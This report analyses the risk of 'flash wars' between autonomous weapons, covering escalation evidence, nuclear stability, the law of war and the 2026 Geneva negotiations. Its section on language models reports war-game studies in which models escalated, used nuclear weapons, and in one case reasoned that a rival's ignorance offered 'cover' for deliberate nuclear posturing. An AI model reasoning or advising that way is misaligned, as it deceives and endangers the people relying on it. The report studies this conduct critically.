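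Trading in the E-Mini is poor evidence about how often weapons would get into loops of reacting to each other. All the traders in the E-Mini see the same price at almost the same moment, and any of them can act on it at once. Weapons have to come within range of each other, and each has only its own sensors' partial view. That makes loops harder to start, but it also gives the weapons' owners far less practice. Trading programs meet every working day, and a firm that loses money on Monday can change its program by Tuesday, whereas two rival weapons may meet for the first time in a crisis.

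In markets, a price that falls far enough also attracts buyers, and their buying stops the fall. Battles have no equivalent mechanism. A destroyed aircraft gives its owners a reason to hit back, so any restraint has to come from the systems' designers or from commanders.

The five-second trading pause worked partly because it stopped everyone at the same instant, so no trader lost by obeying it. But a commander who halts her weapons while the enemy's keep firing may lose those weapons.

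The regulators had complete records and nearly five months to work out what had happened, and the market had already recovered. A government that has just lost a ship to another party's drone would have only its own side's data, and perhaps an hour to work out what had happened.

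## Could an unplanned clash between machines start or widen a war?

A flash war is a hypothetical clash in which automated systems escalate faster than people can intervene. Nobody has yet seen one between armed forces. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* says an uncontrolled slide from crisis to war is "entirely within the realm of possibilities". That is true, but the description covers very different events. Two drones might destroy each other over the sea, and both governments might lose interest within a week. The shooting might instead spread to ships, air defences and troops that nobody had meant to commit, or a government might fear for its nuclear forces.

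A local accident is quite likely if rivals keep autonomous weapons close together. A conventional battle could plausibly spread, but the support for this comes mostly from one war game and comparisons with markets. The nuclear danger has the least direct evidence and probably depends more on where the machines operate than on how fast they shoot.

### From a glint of sunlight to a war

The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer made the best-known version of this argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. They imagine a severe political crisis in which both sides believe war could break out. Each has deployed swarms of drones that coordinate with one another, and the two sides' swarms are close together. The enemy could destroy a swarm that waits for orders, so the software has to respond to signs of an attack within a split second, by evading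 or shooting back. If one side's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket, its swarm fires, the other swarm fires back, and the crisis may become a war that neither government chose. A sudden manoeuvre or a simple malfunction could trigger the same exchange.

The argument has five steps:

1. The weapons respond faster than people can follow, and their owners allow this because a slower swarm would lose.
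2. Rivals keep such weapons within reach of each other during a crisis.
3. A false alarm makes one side's weapons fire.
4. That fire triggers more fire, including from weapons that had no part in the first exchange.
5. When leaders find out, they have a battle on their hands, and they carry on with it.

In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Scharre argues that armed forces are racing to build more autonomous weapons because fast reactions win battles. Some Chinese military academics have speculated about a "battlefield singularity", when combat moves too fast for human decisions to keep up. Accidents could then escalate, because battlefields have no equivalent of the automatic halts that stock exchanges use.

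The argument that an unplanned clash could start or widen a war depends mostly on the claim that fire triggers more fire. If it doesn't, leaders have to deal with an isolated incident, and governments have a lot of practice at playing those down. Altmann and Sauer support the claim with the textbook priced at $23.7 million on Amazon and the flash crash of 2010. Those cases show that a feedback loop can form and spread, but traders watch a shared price, whereas a missile battery 50 kilometres away may receive no information about a fight between drones. They also accept that the mechanism requires both sides to have such weapons.

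A chain of plausible steps can be improbable as a whole. If each of the five steps had a 50 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the full sequence would happen about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). At 80 per cent per step, it would happen about a third of the time. Nobody has real figures for these chances. But even if the risk were only 3 per cent per crisis, the chance of at least one such war over 30 independent crises would be about 60 per cent.

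### Will the machines be fast, close and wrong?

False alarms are common. During the Cold War and afterwards, both the United States and the Soviet Union received mistaken warnings of nuclear attack. Altmann and Sauer mention alarms caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds and by a training tape that someone had accidentally fed into an early-warning system. Each time, people checked again and held back. They had time to check because a ballistic missile would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and a bomber several hours.

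Two swarms flying towards each other at 50 metres a second each will meet in five seconds if they start 500 metres apart, and in 100 seconds if they start ten kilometres apart. A hundred seconds is more time than the Patriot crew had when they mistook a British Tornado for a missile in 2003. It is still not long, but it may be enough for an operator to call off an attack. Governments can also decide before a crisis how far apart to keep the swarms, whereas they can't decide the quality of the other side's software.

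The political scientist Jon Lindsay doubts that armed forces will ever hand over as much to machines as the argument assumes, and he predicts that war at machine speed will always be years away. He argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that commercial AI succeeds because it has plentiful data, many chances to practise and a society that enforces rules, whereas war is rare, confusing and lawless. He adds that computers have tended to create more work for people, who have to build, repair and interpret them, so human institutions and judgement remain central.

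Lindsay draws on the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on the software for President Reagan's planned missile defence. Parnas pointed out that such software must make assumptions about enemy weapons, and that the enemy can change some of those weapons on the day of battle. Armed forces usually repair faulty software in the field. Programmers flew to navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam, trucks carrying computers had debugging notes on their walls. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

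Lindsay's case is strong against machines that plan campaigns or replace generals. But an accidental clash requires only a sensor, a threshold and permission to fire, all of which the *Jarrett*'s Phalanx gun had in 1991. Parnas's objection supports the worry about accidents if states field the software anyway. He expected a missile defence to fail the first time it was used against a real enemy, and that failure could include firing at the wrong thing.

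Lindsay also expects armed forces to use AI mainly in orderly settings with established routines. Peacetime patrols along a disputed border are among the most orderly military activities, because the same ships and drones pass each other every week. But an unplanned exchange of fire during such a patrol could start a war rather than widen an existing one.

People have already made every kind of mistake that could lead to an accidental local clash, often with automated systems involved. There is little reason to think that rival states' autonomous weapons would avoid these mistakes. An accident that wrecks machines and possibly kills some people is therefore plausible without any unusual assumptions.

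### How a small clash might spread

Suppose each side has 100 small drones, and each drone can destroy one other by ramming it. The fight ends after at most 200 losses, probably within a few minutes, however badly the software behaves. Very small drones carry at most a few hundred grams of explosive, so they can do only limited damage to anything large.

The clash can widen only if other weapons join in. Altmann and Sauer note that some systems already fire automatically at the source of incoming fire. Such a system could extend the fight from the drones to the crewed truck that launched them. Air defences might then engage aircraft sent only to observe. Each of these steps depends on somebody having chosen to connect a sensor in one place to a weapon in another. An armed force that keeps a person in control of those connections can limit the spread even if its drones react by themselves.

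RAND, an American research organisation, ran a war game involving autonomous systems for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation, meaning that the conflict grew through actions that were not meant to widen it. Players also switched their systems between different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. This is worrying because a commander who signals this way gives up some of her ability to hold fire just as the crisis gets worse. Her opponent may also miss the signal, since a software setting is not visible from outside.

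Wong and colleagues also expect machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. For instance, a commander might pull back half her drones as a peace gesture, and the other side's software might classify the movement as regrouping before an attack.

This was one exploratory game about weapons that mostly did not exist, so people had to decide how the imagined machines would behave. It is evidence that such escalation can arise in a game, but it does not indicate how often it would happen in a real conflict.

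Autonomous weapons may not have to return fire. Their supporters argue that a machine has no fear or instinct for self-preservation, so it can wait until it is sure, which a frightened 20-year-old at a checkpoint may not be able to do. This is a good argument about what engineers could build. If a drone costs only a few thousand dollars, its owner can risk losing it and set rules that make it hold fire after the first shot.

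But holding fire is risky if the enemy's first volley could destroy most of the swarm. Its commander then faces what Altmann and Sauer call a "use-them-or-lose-them situation", even with no crew at risk. Waiting is easier when the drones are cheap, scattered and quick to replace than when a force has concentrated its strength in a few places. An enemy that learned the drones never shoot first, or never shoot back, could also take its time destroying them.

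### What leaders do when they lose a machine

The best experiments on escalation and drones study the people who decide how to respond. In *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022), 28 people with military experience played seven separate games in teams of three to five. Each team acted as American military planners and had 30 minutes to respond to news that a fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. The aircraft was a Predator drone in four games and a crewed MC-12 in the other three, with all four people aboard killed.

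| Aircraft lost | Teams | Teams that recommended military strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Predator drone | 4 | 0 |
| MC-12 with a crew of four | 3 | 3 |

The split is hard to dismiss as luck, even though there were only seven games. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, random assignment had a 1 in 35 chance of putting all three in the games with a crewed aircraft, because there are 35 ways to choose three teams from seven.

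The discussions differed too. Players who had lost a drone made jokes, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill. One team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". Players who had lost a crew talked about retaliation and bringing the bodies home, although they too tried to limit the response. One of these teams decided to strike a single missile site.

Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American military officers using a similar scenario. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. The difference remained when the pilot of the crewed aircraft had been rescued or captured, so it did not depend only on deaths.

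Real events fit this pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia launched airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. In 2019 Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million. President Trump said, "We had nobody in the drone", and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

Leaders can often treat the loss of a machine as something short of an attack on the nation. This is the most serious difficulty for the flash-war argument, because clashes between uncrewed systems are the easiest for leaders to ignore. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) add in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that there are no known cases of accidental war, although accidents have raised tensions between countries many times.

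But Lin-Greenberg's games leave out several features of the swarm scenario. Katunia's actions were scripted and never responded to the players. The drone was remotely piloted and unarmed, so it could not have fired first. The team lost one aircraft and had half an hour to talk. After a swarm battle, leaders might learn that they had lost 100 drones and a radar crew, that the enemy had lost more, and that both sides' remaining weapons were still on automatic. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken as losses mount.

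One of the restrained teams also planned to send fighter jets to escort later drone flights. This was a mild response by the game's standards, but it would have put pilots into the next encounter.

Countries may also shoot more readily when the target is a drone. In another of Lin-Greenberg's war games, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they expected little retaliation. NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones over their territory, but they intercepted three Russian fighter jets over Estonia without firing (Dizikes, 2025, *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*). If the loss of a drone were a tenth as likely to start a war as the loss of a jet, but happened 20 times as often, the total risk would double. Lin-Greenberg calls this a moral hazard, and leaves open what will change as drones become more autonomous.

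After an accident, a government also has to explain to the other side what happened. It may be telling the truth when it blames its software, but a government that attacked deliberately would use the same excuse. The explanation will not count for much unless the weapons have stopped firing, and a working hotline makes it easier to believe.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, warns that human intervention could make an unplanned clash between machines worse. Its evidence is that investors deepened the flash crash by selling shares. This is only partly convincing, because buyers also helped to end the crash. In a battle, though, a commander who can see only her own side's losses might well send reinforcements into a fight that was about to end.

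A single exchange between uncrewed weapons could start a wider conventional battle, but it probably will not. The danger rises sharply if people die early, if automatic links bring in other forces, or if the clash happens when leaders already expect an attack.

### Advice from language models

The most dramatic headlines about AI and escalation have come from experiments in which large language models act as national leaders or their advisers. The results are relevant to what could happen after a clash, when a headquarters has a few minutes to interpret it and somebody asks a model what to do. Brown, Gould and Hamilton worry that commanders under such pressure would simply accept the answer. The models in these experiments do not guide drones or fire weapons, so the results are not evidence about how two swarms would interact.

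In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had models play invented countries in a series of war games. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play against each other as the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match what they had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

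At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a game in which GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns. Eight of the options were concessions, from minimal ones to surrender, and no model chose any of them. GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive under time pressure. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with a deadline.

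Payne also built accidents into the games, and these are the part closest to an unplanned clash. The program sometimes replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only that player knew it was a mistake; the opponent saw just the action. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war because an accident had raised a lower choice to the maximum. In another game, a player wrote in its notes on its own accident that the rival's ignorance "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". A model that reasons like this would be a poor adviser for resolving a misunderstanding.

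The set-up explains some of the aggression. The states were fictional, a player could win outright, and some scenarios included warnings that an opportunity might not come again or that defeat at a certain turn would be final. No humans played the same games for comparison, and a person playing to win, with no real cities at stake, might also use nuclear weapons more freely than a president would.

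Jensen and colleagues used single questions instead of long games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models recommended what a real country should do. The models gave about 380,000 answers, including answers to variations. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers chose threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also chose no escalation more often than any other model.

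How can models use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of answers in one study and in 95 per cent of games in the other? Part of the difference is repetition. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made some 31 choices per game. If each choice independently carried a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.981³¹ ≈ 0.45

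Repetition alone would therefore lead to nuclear use in just under half the games. The rest of the nuclear use presumably comes from the deadlines, the prospect of victory and the opponent's escalation, which are missing when a model is asked a single question. Asking a model once may therefore not show whether it would be safe throughout a crisis.

The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order, and the five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when the country they were advising was North Korea. That may reflect sensible strategic differences or merely what people have written about North Korea, and the experiment does not show which.

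These studies give good reason to keep language models away from urgent decisions about whether an incident was an attack. They don't show that officers would follow a model's advice, and other models may behave differently. An interceptor drone's software fires according to a sensor reading and a rule, without any reasoning about credibility or national honour.

### When a clash touches nuclear forces

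According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine states with nuclear weapons have promised, in varying terms, that people will make any decision to use them. If they keep that promise, no exchange between drones can turn into a nuclear war by itself. Leaders would have to choose to use nuclear weapons, and the worry is what might push them to do so.

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state confident that it could retaliate can wait to find out what happened, while one that fears losing its weapons has a reason to use them early. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats this as the fundamental question about AI and nuclear risk. It also suggests that people may rely on machines less uncritically as they gain experience with them.

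Autonomous weapons could weaken that confidence even if they carried no nuclear warheads. Horowitz and colleagues describe uncrewed vessels that follow missile submarines, and software that searches large amounts of data for mobile missile launchers. They note that destroying such launchers in time would remain difficult. Altmann and Sauer add that swarms of small drones could attack antennas, sensors and air intakes. A few hundred grams of explosive may be enough to wreck a radar dish, though not to sink a warship. Even if an attacker had little hope of disarming the other side this way, the possibility would make both sides more nervous.

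Suppose an uncrewed vessel is following a missile submarine out of port, and the submarine's automated escort destroys it. The submarine's owner now knows that somebody can track its deterrent, and may wonder whether its other submarines are being followed too. Lin-Greenberg's finding that drone losses provoke little anger is less reassuring here, because the fear comes from what the drone was doing.

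Speed can lower the risk of war as well as raise it. Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation could process warnings and pass on orders faster, leaving leaders more time to think. It could also reduce accidents in nuclear operations if armed forces use it properly. Speed is dangerous when it gives an advantage to whoever shoots first, or when leaders have to trust a machine because they have no time to check it. Altmann and Sauer recount that in 1985 the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, similarly called weapons destabilising if they gave a state in a crisis reasons to attack before it could gather reliable information.

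The states with the most reason to be careful about automation may be the most tempted by it. Horowitz and colleagues expect risky automation to appeal more to a government that doubts its ability to retaliate, because a machine might still respond after an attack had killed or cut off the country's leaders. Such a government might also threaten to automate its launches to intimidate a rival. Payne cites experiments suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more credible because they leave people less control.

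Nuclear-armed states have had many false alarms and accidents without a nuclear war following, which is somewhat reassuring. But Payne points out that this record covers only about 80 years, and that people can study only the crises that ended without nuclear use. In most of those crises, leaders also had time to doubt their instrument readings. None of the war games or simulations tests what leaders would do if a fight between machines had already damaged the radars they needed to check those readings.

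## What do law and military policy already require about predictability?

The law of war already forbids attacks whose effects nobody can limit, and some armed forces have rules for testing autonomous weapons. These rules mainly address harm to civilians near the target or faults inside a single weapon, so they cover a clash between two opposing autonomous weapons only in part, and usually by implication.

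### Three articles from 1977

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that governs wars between states.

- Article 36 obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This is the weapons review.
- Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks with a weapon "the effects of which cannot be limited as required by this Protocol", and attacks that the attacker can expect to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage anticipated.
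- Article 57 requires precautions. People planning an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

The ICRC derives a requirement of predictability from what a commander has to know to obey these articles, though none of them contains the word "predictable". She cannot limit a weapon's effects without knowing roughly what they might be, and she cannot weigh expected harm against anticipated advantage without a forecast of both. To launch an autonomous weapon lawfully, she must be able to forecast everything it might strike while it is active.

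Suppose a loitering munition will destroy one of ten enemy radars in an area and is equally likely to hit any of them. Nine stand in empty fields. The tenth is beside a clinic, and a strike there would kill 20 people. The expected harm is two deaths, which a commander might consider proportionate for an important radar. On the ICRC's strict reading, every possible strike must be lawful, including one on the tenth radar, so she must draw the area to exclude the clinic or use another weapon. Even then, an encounter can add a target she didn't count, such as a foreign ship towing a decoy that imitates the radar.

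Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires only feasible precautions, and several states declared when they joined the protocol that they would judge commanders by the information reasonably available at the time. A surprise that no reasonable commander could have foreseen is therefore not a violation. When rival autonomous weapons meet, the secrecy that makes the other side's weapon hard to predict also helps excuse the commander who failed to predict it. On a stricter reading, a commander who knows that unfamiliar foreign systems are nearby also knows that her forecast is incomplete, so she must shorten the mission or shrink the area until she can bound the effects. That seems the better reading because the rule is about limiting effects, but states have not agreed on it.

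### Is existing law enough?

Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for extra restrictions at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide for itself how people control them. The United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty, as Jurist reported from the November conference.

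Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I. On the last day of the expert group's talks, according to the UN transcript, Türkiye's delegate accepted the text on the understanding that every "must" in it restated duties a state already had. He added that accepting the text did not mean recognising those duties as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The United States has not ratified the protocol either, but it accepts many of the protocol's rules as customary law and reviews new weapons under its own policy.

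The argument for these positions is sensible. Article 51 already prohibits an attack if users cannot limit the weapon's effects, so a new treaty would either repeat the article or forbid something that is now lawful. This is a good argument against repeating the article, but a less convincing one against rules that would settle what it leaves open, such as how much foresight is enough and what evidence a state needs before it fields a weapon.

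The legal scholar Rain Liivoja considers whether to make predictability a legal standard in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Liivoja sees a basis for the idea in existing law and notes that engineers can assess predictability to some extent. But the term is open-ended, criteria are hard to fix in advance, and armed forces want to be unpredictable to their enemies. Liivoja concludes that a future legal instrument should spell out what predictability requires. This is good advice, since predictability depends on who is predicting and in what setting.

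A more serious gap for encounters is that these articles are meant to protect civilians. Two swarms that destroy each other over an empty sea may harm no civilians, and so stay within the protocol's limits even if the exchange starts a war. The rules on attacks also apply only in armed conflict, and an accidental first shot may start one. Other law applies in peacetime, above all the UN Charter's prohibition on the use of force, but it does not specify how engineers should test a weapon. Even if Russia is right that existing law adequately protects civilians, encounters would still need separate rules.

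### What the Geneva drafts would require

The group's rolling text went further than the protocol by describing what users should do in practice. The group's 2023 report had already included limits on the targets, duration and scope of an operation, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS would prohibit the use of weapons if "their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Under the draft, states should ensure that the people responsible for using a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly, including by learning as it operates, without human intervention. Operators should be able to deactivate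 it in time, or it should be able to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. States should also test their weapons, including with realistic simulations.

Some of these measures would help with encounters, although nobody drafted them for that purpose. If two opposing systems must each get a person's approval after three engagements, they can carry out at most six between them before both have to stop, whatever software they run. If only one state observes the limit, it restrains only that state's weapon. The December wording could apply the limit to each weapon or to the whole force. The difference matters because a limit of three per drone would allow a swarm of 100 drones 300 engagements.

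Self-deactivation is similarly valuable because a timer inside a drone still works when jamming has cut off its operator. But the draft accepts either a remote stop or an internal one, so a state could comply with a radio command that fails under jamming, unless "in a timely manner" is read to include when an enemy is present.

The measure on mission parameters has a loophole that matters even more for interacting weapons. Türkiye recorded its understanding that the corresponding paragraph of the later text, 36(d), still permits autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person has authorised. This reading is reasonable, because a drone that needed permission for every turn would be of little use. But self-protection is where one machine reacts to another. A person could authorise a drone to fire on any radar that locks onto it, and the drone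 would still be within its parameters if it fired hours later on a neutral ship whose radar had done so.

Under the December draft, "those responsible for their use", meaning the weapon's own side, must anticipate the effects. The draft doesn't require that a neighbouring state be able to anticipate them. Its closest provision encourages states to exchange their practices for legal reviews voluntarily, as far as security and commercial secrecy allow. Two navies could compare their review procedures in detail and still know nothing about how each other's weapons react.

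### How "predictable and reliable" disappeared

The December draft did not contain the words "predictability", "reliability", "traceability" or "explainability". Acheson (2026) reported in January, in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, that participants in an online consultation had noticed this. Traceability means that people can reconstruct how a system came to act as it did, and explainability means that they can give an understandable reason for what it did.

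By July the draft included the words again. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes paragraph 39(c) of the July draft, which covered all four properties. The draft also required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and called for testing in realistic and variable operational environments. The ICRC considered these duties essential, and argued that together with the ban in paragraph 32 they put into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

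| Date | Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | The four words |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Ban on use | Absent |
| July 2026 | Ban on use, in paragraph 32 | All four present |
| Morning of 3 September 2026 | No change to paragraph 32 announced | Disputed terms kept, with added clarification |
| Final text, 4 September 2026 | Paragraph 32 among those agreed before adoption | "Predictable and reliable" deleted |

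On 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair introduced a revised draft. In his explanation, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he acknowledged that some delegations did not think the terms in paragraph 39 were agreed legal language or had a shared meaning. He kept them because many other delegations cared about them, and added text to explain what each one required. He also softened a neighbouring duty, so that states would ensure that a weapon can be understood rather than that people will understand it, which nobody can guarantee.

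The chair had already removed another paragraph, on manufacturing and transferring weapons that states cannot use lawfully, because some delegations rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal but were ready to accept the rest. South Korea's delegate said the group had reached its destination. Switzerland warned that any further deletion could endanger the whole package.

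*US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) summarizes a Washington Post investigation into the last 15 hours of negotiation, when further text was deleted. According to the investigation's anonymous sources, American and Russian diplomats had three things removed: the wording about operating weapons in a "predictable and reliable" manner, provisions on ethical considerations, and a requirement that people review military targets selected by AI before an attack. Each country had brought about ten legal experts to a closed meeting, nearly twice as many people as other delegations, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the rewriting.

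The American and Russian foreign ministries did not reply to the newspaper, so the account of who did what depends on those sources. There is other evidence that the deletion happened. Austria complained publicly the following week that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Liivoja confirms in the abstract that the group repeatedly considered the phrase "adequately predictable" and failed to agree on it.

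The American delegate had already given a reason on 3 September, when he praised the draft's overall approach but wanted it to state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything else. "Predictable" is not a term in the protocol, so the objection has some merit. The draft could also have met it by placing the word in a list of recommended measures.

The group adopted its report by consensus on the evening of 4 September. The ban in paragraph 32 appears to have survived, because Türkiye listed that paragraph among the agreed "must" provisions a few hours before adoption and the Post's list of deletions does not include it. When the chair presented the report the following week, he described measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that the weapon's use and anticipated effects "in different circumstances can be understood". He also listed a requirement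 for human control and judgement, and measures on responsibility. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) finds that the report does not fully reflect the progress made, but is enough to start negotiations.

If the ban remains, losing the words probably matters less to a commander than to an engineer. A commander still may not use a weapon whose effects she cannot anticipate. But the deleted requirement applied to the weapon's functions, so testers could have measured them and rejected the weapon before anyone deployed it. Losing traceability would matter too, because investigators can reconstruct an encounter only if both machines kept records.

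### Two more years of drafting

The group's report is not binding. It went to the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, where states had to decide what to do with it. In 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). By August 2026, the campaign counted more than 70 such states, 66 of them parties to the CCW (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). By the middle of the conference, it counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

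The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution, which 156 states supported, also called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a new resolution (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). These votes show widespread support for negotiation, but they cannot bind the CCW, where the 66 parties ready to negotiate were a majority but not a consensus.

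| State or group | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | 25 days of treaty negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador, as chair of the responsible committee | 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028 |
| United Kingdom | A new CCW mandate that built on the report and could win broad support |
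| China | A mutually acceptable mandate, reached by consensus |
| Türkiye | A record of what states agree on, and no step towards a binding treaty |
| United States | Voluntary norms |
| Russia | Further discussion in the CCW, without new restrictions |

The conference ended on 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) relays the Guardian's account that Russian objections defeated the treaty mandate and states settled for a weaker one, "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not carry any legal obligations. The experts have 2027 and 2028 to do this. The Swiss president of the conference called it a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

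The experts may reopen the question of predictability, but the same states can block the word again. Countries that want a treaty could also negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines in the 1990s. Such a treaty would govern encounters between its members' weapons, but if the United States and Russia stayed out, it would not cover encounters between American and Russian systems.

### National policies

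Liivoja notes that national policies on military AI largely avoid the term "predictability". Some still effectively require it, and the US policy is the most detailed of these.

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. First Amendment Watch reports that it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Tests must show that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" who take countermeasures. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt its operator for further instructions. Designers must also minimise the likelihood and harm of failures that could lead to unintended engagements.

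The directive defines failure broadly. Possible causes include jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations, as well as software errors and malfunctions. If a foreign ship's decoy draws an American munition into an unintended attack, that is a failure under the directive even if every component worked to specification. Testers must also analyse emergent behaviour, which arises from a system's interactions without anyone having designed it. This rule comes closer to addressing the problem of encounters than anything in the Geneva drafts. But the directive does not require testers to model another state's autonomous systems. It refers to an "adversary" who takes countermeasures to defeat the weapon. A foreign patrol drone may have no such aim and may just be following its own rules nearby.

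Its exemptions are also unfortunate for encounters. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Several kinds do not need this approval:

- human-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks by engaging objects such as missiles;
- human-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels by engaging objects, an exemption added in 2023;
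- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as some kinds of jamming.

Weapons exempt from the senior review must still pass the tests, but the officials best placed to consider the diplomatic consequences do not have to examine them. The exempt weapons include jammers, ships' guns and armed escorts for drones, which are among the systems most likely to encounter another state's machines first. For other weapons, the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms.

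In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the Pentagon's 2023 directive within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The relevant passage of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but does not mention predictability or encounters. Yu reports that the Pentagon had not released the update by late September. Yu also cites the Post's observation that the directive resembles some of the clauses deleted in Geneva. The United States thus holds its own forces to a standard close to one it reportedly would not accept in an international text. These positions are consistent because the Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own directive, but other states cannot rely on a policy that may change every year.

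Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published in November 2024, covers all military AI, from office software to weapons. It puts into practice five ethical principles that the Ministry of Defence adopted in 2022. The reliability principle requires a system to perform as expected within set limits, and requires the ministry to keep reviewing those limits as the system learns or enters new contexts. A sea that has recently filled with foreign drones is a new context in the ordinary sense, so a conscientious British team would examine how its system behaves there. However, the principle does not specifically require the team to consider another state's autonomous weapons.

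The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is a set of voluntary commitments. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including Britain but neither Russia nor China. They undertake to test military AI rigorously within its "well-defined uses", and to build in safeguards that can detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that does not behave as intended. Testing within defined uses is sound engineering, but those uses may not include encounters between autonomous weapons. The safeguards are more helpful because they can work even if nobody predicted the cause, provided that the system or its operator detects the problem in time.

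### The ship and the drone under these rules

None of these rules expressly requires a state to consider how its system will behave when it meets another state's autonomous system. In the earlier example, a ship's air defence fires at an unarmed patrol drone that has turned to photograph the ship's radar. The rules leave much of that encounter uncovered, especially if it happens in peacetime.

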